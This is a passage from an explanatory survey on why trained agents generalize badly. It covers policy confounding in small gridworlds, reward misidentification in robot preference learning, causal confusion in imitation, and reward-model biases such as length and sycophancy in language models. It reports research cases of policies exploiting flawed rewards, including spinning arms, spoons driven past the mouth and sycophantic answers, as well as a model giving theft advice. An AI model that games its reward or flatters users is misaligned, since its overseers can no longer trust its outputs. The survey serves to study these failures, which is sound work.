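In all three worlds, PPO's return on the changed version rose at first, then fell as the agent settled on a route. This fall could not be predicted from its return on the original version. DQN still performed optimally on both versions long after it had settled on a policy.

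To check the cause, the researchers took the PPO agent's observations in the T-Maze, switched the remembered signal from green to purple and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps of training, the signal had a strong effect in the top right cell, where the agent has to choose an exit. The effect was weaker after 30,000 steps and had disappeared after 100,000. Over the same period, the signal's effect in the starting cell grew. This is good evidence that the agent learned to use the signal at the exit and then stopped, as the theory predicts.

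It is less clear that the agent has a wrong goal. If it slides onto the bottom route and walks straight to the purple exit, its behaviour is consistent with the goal "leave by the exit at the end of this route". The agent had also used the signal correctly earlier in training, so a little more tuning might restore that ability. But a low average return does not show whether the agents walked to the wrong exit or got lost, and Suau and colleagues describe the failures as bad habits rather than wrong goals.

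### Replay buffers and random actions

If policy confounding comes from a narrow range of experience, a wider range should help. DQN's success in the T-Maze depended on a replay buffer of 100,000 steps. With a buffer of 10,000, its return in the icy maze fell after early exploration, because the buffer soon held only steps from DQN's latest policies, which were very similar to one another. Buffer size also affected DQN's performance in the other two worlds.

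DQN normally chose all its actions at random at first and stopped doing so after 20,000 steps. When it instead kept choosing 10% of its actions at random, it coped with the ice even with the small buffer.

For PPO, replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one 20% of the time prevented the decline in performance in the icy T-Maze. The noise also helped in Diversion but was not enough in Key2Door.

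A likely reason is that a few random moves rarely bring the agent to the door without the key. A later version of Key2Door gives a rough idea of how rarely this happens. The agent there can only move left or right, so replacing 20% of its actions with random ones would make an otherwise optimal agent take the wrong action 10% of the time. An agent that errs this often has the key on 99.9% of its visits to the cell nearest the door.

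More noise would produce more of these cases, but enough noise can change which policy is best. For example, if random steps could send an agent over a cliff, the best policy is to stay further from the edge. Random actions can also be unsafe for a machine in the real world.

### The advantage function

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, traces PPO's failure to a detail of its usual implementation. Methods such as PPO adjust the probability of each action the agent has tried, in proportion to a score. One possible score is the Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. PPO normally uses the advantage instead:

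A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the value that the critic estimates, and the signal δ described earlier is a simple estimate of the advantage.

Subtracting V(s) makes updates from a limited sample less noisy, which is the usual reason for doing it. It does not change the average update, because it lowers the score of every action in a state by the same amount and the effects cancel out. Suau argues that subtracting V(s) also protects against policy confounding.

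Suppose the critic uses only the variables in Φ, so it gives the same estimate V(Φ(s)) to all states in which those variables have the same values. This estimate averages the Q-values of all the state-action pairs in the group, weighted by how often each occurs. Let p be the share of one pair (s, a), and let Q̃ be the average Q-value of the others. Then

V(Φ(s)) = p × Q(s, a) + (1 − p) × Q̃.

Subtracting this from Q(s, a) gives

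A(s, a) = (1 − p) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

The factor 1 − p shrinks the score of a common pair but hardly changes that of a rare one.

Suau illustrates this with a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. If it goes to the door without the key, it has ignored part of its current observation. In the earlier version, the same mistake would have been a failure to use its memory.

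Suppose that the critic uses only the agent's location, and consider the cell nearest the door. Moving right opens the door if the agent has the key. The Q-value of moving right is always 1 with the key and 0 without it, but the advantages depend on how often the policy takes the best action:

| How often the policy takes the best action | How often the agent has the key in this cell | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
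|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In the first row, the agent has the key and moves right 0.832 × 0.5 = 41.6% of the time, so the factor 1 − p is 0.584. The average Q-value of the other pairs is about 0.477, which gives an advantage of 0.584 × (1 − 0.477) ≈ 0.305.

Training on Q-values reinforces moving right equally strongly every time the agent opens the door, even once this is routine. When the agent tries to open the door without the key, its score is 0, so nothing directly discourages the mistake. Training on advantages strongly discourages this mistake, and routine successes eventually have almost no effect.

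A large score for a rare mistake can help only if the mistake appears in the training data. In the last row of the table, the agent almost never reaches this cell without the key. At that stage, it may matter more that routine successes no longer change the network much, so they are less likely to overwrite what it learned earlier.

### Testing the advantage function

Suau trained agents on either Q-values or advantages in all three worlds, again with 10 random seeds. With PPO, both kinds of agent did well in the original worlds, but only those trained on advantages did well in the changed versions. REINFORCE, a simpler on-policy method, gave similar results.

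These results seem to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which PPO failed even though it uses advantages by default. Suau hypothesizes that normalization caused the failure. Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch of training data, usually by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This can make very small advantages large again. For example, if a batch contains three advantages of 0.006 and one of −0.018, their mean is 0 and their sample standard deviation is 0.012, so normalization turns 0.006 into 0.5.

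In the new Key2Door, PPO did badly on the changed version with advantage normalization and well without it. This supports the hypothesis, but it is not an exact repeat of the earlier experiment, because the agent could now see whether it had the key and PPO's learning rate was four times as high. The new T-Maze also differed from the old one, with a step penalty of 0.01 instead of 0.1.

Using more data in each update should also help agents trained on Q-values. Q-values and advantages give the same update on average, so the difference between them comes from limited samples. A small batch may contain only visits to the door in which the agent has the key, while a larger one is more likely to include some in which it doesn't. Larger batches improved PPO's performance with Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze.

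In the T-Maze, agents trained on Q-values settled on the top route after green and the bottom route after purple. Those trained on advantages kept varying their routes and continued to respond to the signal throughout the maze. Advantages may therefore help partly by keeping behaviour varied, much as random actions do. The experiments do not show how much of the benefit comes from this and how much from giving rare mistakes more weight.

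The scaling argument also assumes that at least part of the Q-value comes from returns the agent actually collected. If a network estimated the Q-value entirely from the same reduced set of variables, the identity would no longer hold in this form. Suau says that the advantage function can reduce policy confounding but does not guarantee that an agent will learn to use the right variables.

### Earlier evidence from larger environments

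The clean demonstrations of policy confounding all come from very small environments that Suau and colleagues designed to expose it. The researchers do not establish how common it is in realistic settings, but they reinterpret several earlier findings from larger environments as examples of it.

One example comes from Atari games, where the same actions always led to the same result, so an agent could do well by memorizing a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) tested the Brute, an algorithm built to exploit this by repeating the best sequence it has found while occasionally trying random changes. When the game was changed to repeat the previous action 25% of the time instead of carrying out the new one, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders.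 DQN's score fell only from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and rose from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders.

This shows that memorized moves can be enough in a predictable game, but not that ordinary agents rely on them. The Brute's designers built it to rely on memorized moves. DQN also trained on the unpredictable game, so it did not have to transfer a policy from the predictable one.

A video game timer is a more natural example. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, with a reward for moving to the right. Maps of which pixels mattered most highlighted the timer and scoreboard. An agent shown only the scoreboard could still reach the same training reward of 5,000. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and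 from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the improvement is modest but credible.

The timer indicates the agent's position only if the agent always moves through the level at the same pace, so this is plausibly a case of policy confounding. An agent can thus come to rely on a variable that should not matter, as well as drop one it needs. But the maps also highlighted clouds and other background objects, which shift backwards as the character moves forward. That correlation comes from how the game draws its scenery, and not only from the agent's routine.

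Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested whether simulated robots could take over from one another. They trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four types of robot and four training methods. They then started each agent from the middle of a successful run by another agent. The table shows how often agents failed, usually by falling over, for two of the robots. In the relay columns, both agents had trained with the same method but different random seeds.

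| Training method | Humanoid, from the agent's own runs | Humanoid, relay | Ant, from the agent's own runs | Ant, relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.9% | 81.6% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| SAC | 0.9% | 38.0% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| TD3 | 0.6% | 60.5% | 1.1% | 10.0% |

Each humanoid agent balanced in its own posture and often fell when it took over from one with a different posture. The ant has four legs and is much easier to keep upright. The humanoids' falls are capability failures, and unfamiliarity with the other postures may be enough to explain them. Suau and colleagues suggest that the agents rely on features of their own habitual postures, but the relay test does not show which features the networks do not use.

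The results also suggest that replay buffers may not be enough to prevent these failures. SAC and TD3 are off-policy methods that reuse old experience, but many of their agents still failed.

Lan and colleagues reduced the failures by sometimes restarting an SAC agent from a state it had reached earlier in training. They picked states from which the agent had once done well but its estimated return was now low. In the humanoid relay with other SAC agents, this cut the failure rate from 38.0% to 5.8% without extra training steps. Choosing the old states at random lowered the rate only to 19.7%. Starting from other agents' states lowered it to 13.2% when the states came from 16 agents, but raised it to 55.7% when they came from only one.

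Suau also cites evidence from MuZero, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. *What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He and colleagues, 2023) found that this model evaluates unseen policies poorly. Reliance on regularities in the agent's own behaviour would explain this, though limited data could have the same effect. MuZero partly avoids the problem by concentrating its search on actions its policy already favours, where the model is more accurate.

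Another way to widen an agent's experience is to let it explore for a while at the start of each training episode before it tries to earn rewards. *Explore-Go* (2024) introduced this method with a small example in which the background colour was spuriously correlated with the best action. Training on more of the states the agent could reach kept it from relying on the colour. The method improved performance on only some of the Procgen games.

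## How does this differ from learning the wrong reward?

In the games described so far, a few lines of code compute the reward. Nobody can write such code for "give a helpful answer", so designers often train a reward model on human judgements and then train the policy on its output. If the reward model learns a spurious correlation from the judgements, the policy learns the wrong behaviour because that behaviour earns the most reward in training. The coin agent, by contrast, ran past coins even though only coins had ever earned it a reward.

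### Learning a reward from comparisons

People usually find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to put a number on each. A designer can therefore show raters pairs of trajectories, record which one they prefer, and fit a reward model to their choices. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers trajectory τ_B to trajectory τ_A as

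P(τ_B over τ_A) = e^r(τ_B) / (e^r(τ_A) + e^r(τ_B)),

where r(τ) is the sum of the rewards that the reward model gives along the trajectory. If τ_B has a total of 3 and τ_A has a total of 1, the probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that the raters made are as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model in place of a written reward function.

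Many reward functions can fit the same set of human choices. Suppose raters compare clips from CoinRun levels in which the coin always lies against the end wall. Whenever the agent reaches the coin, it also reaches the wall, so a reward for touching the wall fits the raters' choices as well as a reward for touching the coin. The raters have made no mistakes, and more clips of the same kind would not distinguish the two rewards.

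Comparisons can also mislead a reward model without any spurious correlation, because they do not record how much better one option is. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example in which a rater always values one type of action, A, at 1. The rater values another type, B, at 10 in 40% of cases but at 0 in the other 60%, where they overlook its merit. Type B averages 4 even by these ratings, but type A wins most of the comparisons.

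### Three robots with the wrong reward

Tien and colleagues (2022, revised 2023) tested what happens when a policy optimizes a reward model that fits its data well. They use the term "reward misidentification" for the failure in which the reward model has low error on held-out comparisons but a policy trained on it does badly under the true reward.

The three main tasks are simulations. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot has to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it has to scratch a spot on a person's arm. Each task comes with a written reward function, which the researchers treated as the true reward and used in place of human raters, so every label in the main experiment was correct.

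To get a mixture of good and bad attempts, they trained an expert policy on the true reward and replaced a share of its actions, ranging from none to all, with random ones. This gave 324 trajectories, which form 52,326 possible pairs. They fitted a reward model to all of these pairs, then trained a new policy on it and, for comparison, another on the true reward, each for a million steps.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success rate of the policy trained on the reward model | Success rate of the policy trained on the true reward |
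|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The feeding robot is the clearest example of what went wrong. In the data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, and hardly any trajectory went behind the person's head. The reward model could use the spoon's signed distance from the mouth along this line, which was negative in front of the face and positive behind it. In the data, a higher value usually meant a better attempt, so the model learned to reward an increase in the signed distance when it should have rewarded a decrease in the absolute distance.

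For example, a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth, at the mouth, or 15 cm behind it has a signed distance of −10, 0 or 15 cm. A reward that falls as absolute distance increases is highest at the mouth, but one that rises with signed distance is highest behind the head. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the head and past it. It still fed the person in 60% of trials, perhaps because the spoon passes the mouth on the way.

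The Reacher arm learned to fold up and spin. In the reward model's training data, speed correlated slightly with reward, so the model gave a small bonus for speed. No trajectory in the data had the arm spinning very fast, so the bonus barely reduced the model's accuracy. The policy could spin the arm much faster, which made the bonus many times larger. The reward model correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it scored a folded arm that was spinning above both.

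The data covered little despite the large number of pairs. All 52,326 comparisons came from the same 324 trajectories, and the unseen test pairs came from 60 more that the researchers had generated in the same way. High accuracy on the test pairs shows that the reward model can rank attempts like those in its training data, but it is little evidence that the model can rank the attempts a policy will find as it is optimized for a higher score.

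More data of the same kind helped in some tasks more than in others. As the number of pairs rose from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326, the success rate in Feeding rose from 0.057 to 0.437 to 0.603. In Itch Scratching it never exceeded 0.013. In Reacher it rose from 0.040 to 0.100, but the average true return was much worse with the largest data set than with either smaller one.

### Ruling out a fault in policy training

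Even if the reward model is right, a policy trained on it might also fail because reinforcement learning could stop at a policy that scores poorly on that model. To check this, Tien and colleagues took a policy trained on the reward model and one trained on the true reward, and scored each with both rewards. They also tested HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed.

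| Task | Learned return, policy trained on the reward model | Learned return, policy trained on the true reward | True return, policy trained on the reward model | True return, policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 277.2 | 124.0 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 16.6 | 10.3 | −47.2 | 248.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 190.6 | 816.0 | 1,236.7 | 3,446.6 |

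In the first three tasks, the reward model gives the bad policy a higher score than the good one. Reinforcement learning worked correctly, since it found a policy that scores higher under that reward model. A better training algorithm would not have switched to the good policy, because that would have lowered the score.

In HalfCheetah, by contrast, the reward model trained on the largest data set scores the good policy more than four times as high as the policy that training produced, so it would have rewarded good running if training had found it. The researchers attribute this failure to reinforcement learning and expect that more tuning and longer training would fix it. With only 780 comparisons, however, the model learned even this simple reward incorrectly.

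### What makes misidentification more likely

Tien and colleagues use the term "distractor features" for inputs to a reward model that have no effect on the true reward. In Reacher, these include joint angles and speeds, since the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and how hard the motors work. Removing all the distractors improved the policy drastically, and the more of them the researchers left in, the worse the policy did. In Feeding, removing them did not help. The misleading feature there was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward, so no designer would have removed it.

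In one condition, simulated raters chose between the options at random, with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model, and so mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs. The resulting reward models were at least as accurate on test pairs as those from perfect raters, but the policies trained on them did far worse.

The researchers also used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of situations, to compare learned rewards with the true one. In Feeding, over the situations in the comparison data, the reward model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one trained on perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). Over the situations that policies reached in reinforcement learning, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130), so checking only the comparison data would have favored the worse reward model.

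A reward model has to infer the reward from its inputs, so it can fail when those inputs leave out relevant information. This failure has no counterpart when the reward is correct. In another feeding experiment, a policy trained with a reward model that had full information succeeded 97.3% of the time. When the researchers hid the inputs that describe the food, the success rate dropped to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time without those inputs. The true reward already reflected whether the food arrived, so the policy did not need to observe the food.

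Two possible remedies also failed. Penalizing the policy for straying from the comparison data made performance worse, because the policy exploited the penalty as well. Collecting comparisons of the policy's own behaviour should in principle expose the error. The researchers tried this for 50 rounds, adding ten new trajectories each time, but the policy remained poor while the test error stayed very low. They describe this experiment as preliminary, and more data or better-chosen comparisons might still work.

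### What each research design isolates

Tien and colleagues train two policies on the same task, with the same robot and the same person, but with different rewards. One policy does well, so the task must be learnable, and the reward is the only relevant difference between them. The environment does not change before the test, but a distribution shift still occurs because the policy trained with the reward model moves away from the situations on which that model learned.

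Langosco and colleagues create a distribution shift by changing the levels while keeping the coded reward the same, so a faulty reward model can't explain the failure. The agent does well until the levels change, which suggests that the failure comes from what the policy learned in training.

Each design isolates one cause by excluding the other, and neither design can show which cause is more common. When a developer trains a policy on a reward model and then deploys it in a new environment, either cause, or both, could explain a failure.

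### Telling two coin agents apart

For example, two CoinRun agents might train on levels with the coin against the end wall. One receives the true reward of 10 for touching the coin, while the other receives its reward from a reward model that has learned to give 10 for touching the wall. If both agents then run past a coin placed halfway along a level and continue to the end, a video would not show which agent received which reward.

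One test is to score each agent's run with the reward it received in training. The first agent's run scores 0 under the true reward because it missed the coin, while the second agent's run scores 10 under the reward model. The same test distinguishes goal misgeneralization from specification gaming.

The test should use the runs that went wrong, because an average over all runs includes those where the agent hit the coin by accident. A reward model's scores have no natural scale, so a learned return of 277 means little on its own. Tien and colleagues solved this by scoring a good policy for comparison. In the coin example, a person could play the level, collect the coin and check whether that run scores higher than the agent's failed run.

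Another test is to continue training on levels where the coin moves. The first agent now loses 10 points whenever it misses a coin, so training pushes it towards looking for coins. The second agent loses nothing by missing them, and because touching a coin ends the episode in CoinRun, hitting one on the way would prevent it from getting its reward for reaching the wall. If the reward model stays fixed, further training would teach this agent to dodge coins. Adding varied levels, which solved the problem for the original CoinRun agents, would therefore make this one worse at collecting coins.

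| Cause | Symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy learned a proxy goal from a correct reward | It does well in training and competently does something else in new situations | The training reward scores the bad run below a good one, and training on distinguishing situations helps | Add distinguishing situations to training |
| The reward model learned the wrong reward | The policy earns a high learned reward but does badly by the designer's standard | The reward model scores the bad run above a good one, and further training does not help | Correct the reward model and check it on what the policy does |
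| Reinforcement learning did not find a good policy | The policy does poorly even in training | The training reward scores the bad run below a good one in the training situations themselves | Train for longer or tune the training method |

### What counts as a correct reward

The scoring test has a philosophical weakness. The two rewards are the same at every step until the coin moves, so training on either one could have produced the same policy. The test would still classify the two agents' failures differently, because the rewards differ on levels that neither agent encountered in training.

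*Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes to classify failures by their main cause. A failure is one of outer alignment if the main cause was incorrect rewards in training, and one of inner alignment if it was inductive biases. By this rule, both coin agents have inner alignment failures, since neither received an incorrect reward in training. Tien's robots have outer alignment failures. The Reacher arm, for example, was incorrectly given high rewards for spinning during its own training.

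Others dispute that the first coin agent's reward was correct. *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, a forum post, claims that if training successfully optimizes its objective, any failure to generalize to deployment is a fault of the outer objective. It treats evolution as an optimizer for reproduction, and classes birth control as an outer failure and masturbation as an inner one. The likely reasoning is that modern birth control did not exist while human desires evolved, so selection could not act on it, whereas masturbation did exist and selection failed to remove it.

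On this view, CoinRun's reward function and training levels should be judged together. If the coin is always by the wall in those levels, the designer has not specified coins as the goal. On the opposing view, the reward function should be judged over every possible situation, so the coin reward is correct. The forum post *on the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* argues that the answer depends on how people divide responsibility between the reward function and the training process, and that they should settle this division explicitly.

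No experiment can decide how to divide responsibility. But adding new levels to training is enough to help the coin agent whose reward function is correct on them, while the agent with the wall reward also needs a new reward. This difference is a good reason to keep calling the first reward correct, and calling both cases "a wrong reward" would hide it. The critics are right, though, that a correct reward function is of little use until training includes situations where it matters.

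The distinction is also less clear because a reward model is itself a trained network. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists two similar problems separately: reward models can generalize badly even from correctly labelled comparisons, and policies can generalize badly even from perfectly correct rewards. In both cases, the training data are consistent with several solutions, and the network learns one of them.

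To locate the source of a failure, Shah and colleagues distinguish between the ideal objective, which is what the designer wants, the design objective, which is what training uses, and the revealed objective, which is what the system's behaviour shows it to be pursuing. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is specification gaming or outer misalignment, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives is goal misgeneralization. With a reward model, the design objective is also learned, so a spurious correlation can cause either gap.

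Both failures can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a designer may specify a goal imperfectly and the agent may then generalize badly from it. Suppose the wall agent had learned to keep moving right, as the original coin agent's actor had, and someone made the end wall permeable. If the reward model gives reward for each step spent touching the wall, the agent would run straight through, earning little reward and missing the coins. The scoring test would point to the policy and leave the bad reward model undetected, but scoring a good run would reveal it. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) also warns that it can be hard to tell goal misgeneralization from reward hacking in specific cases.

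When the reward model and the policy are trained together, the reward model's errors affect the data it learns from next. If it overvalues a feature, the policy produces more of that feature, and raters see more of it in the next round of comparisons. Behaviour that the reward model undervalues disappears from the data. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that errors can accumulate this way and become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied alternatives. Policy confounding similarly narrows an agent's experience, but in joint training the narrowing also affects the data used to learn the reward.

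### Fixed data and copied actions

In offline preference learning, the reward model learns from a fixed collection of trajectories before policy training begins. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks to study spurious correlations in such collections. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful trajectories go straight to the goal and stop there, so still water predicts success. A reward model can learn to reward still water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere. These three tasks use the same environment in training and testing, so a change of environment cannot explain the failure. In the other three, spurious cues such as the goal's usual position hold in 90% of training environments but no longer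 hold in testing.

Chen and colleagues tried to choose more useful comparisons. Their method estimates how uncertain the reward model is and picks the trajectory whose rank would reduce this uncertainty most. It then collects comparisons until it can place the trajectory in an ordered list. Each placement implies many further preferences without more comparisons, because a trajectory preferred to one item on the list is also preferred to everything below that item.

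In one task where the agent had to avoid lava, the new method raised the average return from 8.70 to 17.65 and cut the standard deviation from 12.83 to 1.97. The standard method's returns varied widely because some of its five runs learned the spurious goal and others did not. The new method had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but each task had only five runs, and the researchers describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

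Spurious correlations can also cause failures when there is no reward, as in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car that learns from recordings of a human driver. In one version, the recordings show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy can predict braking very well by learning to brake when the light is on. On the road it then fails to brake for pedestrians, because the light comes on only after someone brakes. A policy whose input excludes the dashboard drives better, even though it has less information.

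Printing the expert's previous action on the screen created the same problem in Pong. A policy given this information predicted unseen expert actions more accurately than one without it, but scored lower when it played. In earlier driving experiments in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a policy given the car's past positions also predicted the expert's actions better than one without them, but it drove little more than half as far and had about twice as many collisions.

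As with the reward models, accuracy on held-out data was misleading, because that data came from the expert and the learner failed only when its own actions determined what happened next. de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs. They then found the right subset either by asking the expert about states where the subsets disagreed, or by letting the network act on different subsets and comparing the returns. More recently, *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) trained a simulated two-armed robot among six irrelevant cubes with fixed colours and positions, then changed the cubes.

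### Reward models for language

Language models have made this problem more pressing, because developers train many of them with reward models. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, list response length and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) among the features that reward models exploit. They prove that, under their assumptions about how the data arise, a method can recover the factors that reflect people's preferences. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) planted sycophancy in the training data and found that, on natural examples, a standard Bradley-Terry reward model was generally the least accurate of the methods compared, particularly when the contamination was heavy.

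Researchers often test for such biases with fixed sets of answers. For example, *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) compared the scores of answers rewritten to different lengths with the same content. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) measured how length affects predicted rewards, and reduced this effect by separating the features that should affect the reward from those that should not.

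Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction worked. Removing one bias from a reward model may lead the policy to exploit another. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length, which they set at 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They ran each setting with four random seeds. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8:

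| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well its confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the decline. The researchers attribute the decline to pressure shifting from length to confidence, since shorter answers have less room for hedging, which reward models tend to score poorly. This fits the rise in confidence, but that rise was small compared with the 15-point loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out what it knew, and the experiment does not separate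 the two explanations.

Their theoretical argument starts from a formula for the best policy when training penalizes departures from a starting policy π_ref:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(R(x, y)/β).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The result depends on which answers the starting policy tends to give, information that a fixed test set may not contain. Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data but different starting policies. The correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds but shifts another bias in the second, shifts another bias without any gain in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth, lowering the true reward. Any score computed on the test data is the same in all four cases, even if the data include the true reward of each answer.

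The formula also shows why ranking accuracy is not enough. Doubling every reward leaves all the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving β.

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only when the researchers retested them. Twelve others reported better results from a trained policy but did not track the other biases, and the rest did not measure how the correction affected the true reward of a policy's outputs. One published correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But when the researchers used the corrected models to pick the best of several answers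 to school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points with one of the models.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers run the corrected reward model against at least two starting policies and measure the length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers as well as their correctness. Tien's robot experiments support this advice, because the faults appeared only after a policy had optimized the reward.

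## Do language models trained with correct rewards fail this way?

Length bias and sycophancy come from what reward models learn, so they do not show whether language models can fail on a correct reward. A clear case must meet three conditions: the reward was correct, an identified feature correlated with it in training, and the model stayed competent when that feature changed. The first condition is the hardest to meet. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains that the reward may come from human annotation or from automatic feedback, such as the result of running code. With human annotation, the model may give a bad answer only because the raters or the reward model preferred it.

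Automatic checks come closest to the game code that rewarded the coin agent. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's answer y with a reference answer y*:

R(y, y*) = 1 if y is equivalent to y*, and 0 otherwise.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes such rewards as reliable and says that the policy cannot directly manipulate them. This is fair for maths problems with one numerical answer, but less so for code, which is usually checked with a set of tests. If the tests for a squaring function try only 2 and 3, a program that returns 4 for 2 and 9 for 3 passes even if it cannot square any other number. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites several studies of imperfect checkers, including one on the wrong solutions they accept. Even a perfect check of the final answer is only a partial reward if the designer also cares how the model got there.

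Some of this literature also uses the term "spurious rewards", which is distinct from spurious correlations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses it for reward signals unrelated to the real task, such as random rewards. Experiments with spurious rewards make the reward wrong on purpose, so they are not evidence about failures under a correct reward.

### Two examples from 2022

Shah and colleagues gave two early examples from language models. In one, InstructGPT gave competent advice on stealing from a grocery store. GPT-3, the model OpenAI had tuned to make InstructGPT, responded to the same question with a list of similar questions, such as how to get away with murder. Tuning had therefore made the model better at answering, but the example does not show why it answered this question.

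The raters may not have preferred refusals. Even if they did, the reward model might have scored refusals badly because it was trained on few harmful questions. The policy would be at fault only if the reward model also favoured refusals. The correlation between informative answers and good answers in the training data is also a guess, so the example meets only the competence condition.

The other example involves Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues prompted it to evaluate expressions such as j + o − 6, with the instruction to give the value once it knew all the variables. The prompt included ten sample dialogues, each with an expression that had exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asked the user for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's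 6?" and gave the answer 8 only after the user replied.

Here the correlation is easy to identify, because a question came before the answer in every sample dialogue. Gopher also kept its skill at arithmetic. But the model picked up the pattern from its prompt, without any reward or further training. The example shows that a language model can learn an unintended rule when correct examples fit more than one rule, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning produces such rules.

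### Training only on problems that have an answer

The closest match to the coin experiment is *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025), which used PPO to train four language models on about 40,000 competition math problems. A program gave a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. Each question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, but every problem in the standard training set had an answer, so always giving one never reduced the reward.

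The researchers then tested the models on unanswerable questions, some of which they made by having another language model remove information from ordinary problems or make it vague. One problem gave the average of the numbers left after one was erased from a run of consecutive whole numbers, but no longer stated that the run started at 1. A trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

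All four models refused less often after training. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The researchers also repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which "I don't know" received a reward of 1 and any other answer received 0. Each cell below gives the result of standard training, then the result with this mixture.

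| Model | Refusals on unanswerable maths problems | Refusals on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |

The effect extended to factual questions even though the added problems were all mathematical. However, the mixture lowered accuracy on one small set of competition problems by 3 to 10 percentage points. Replacing only 1% of the problems made little difference, and the smallest model needed 30% of them replaced.

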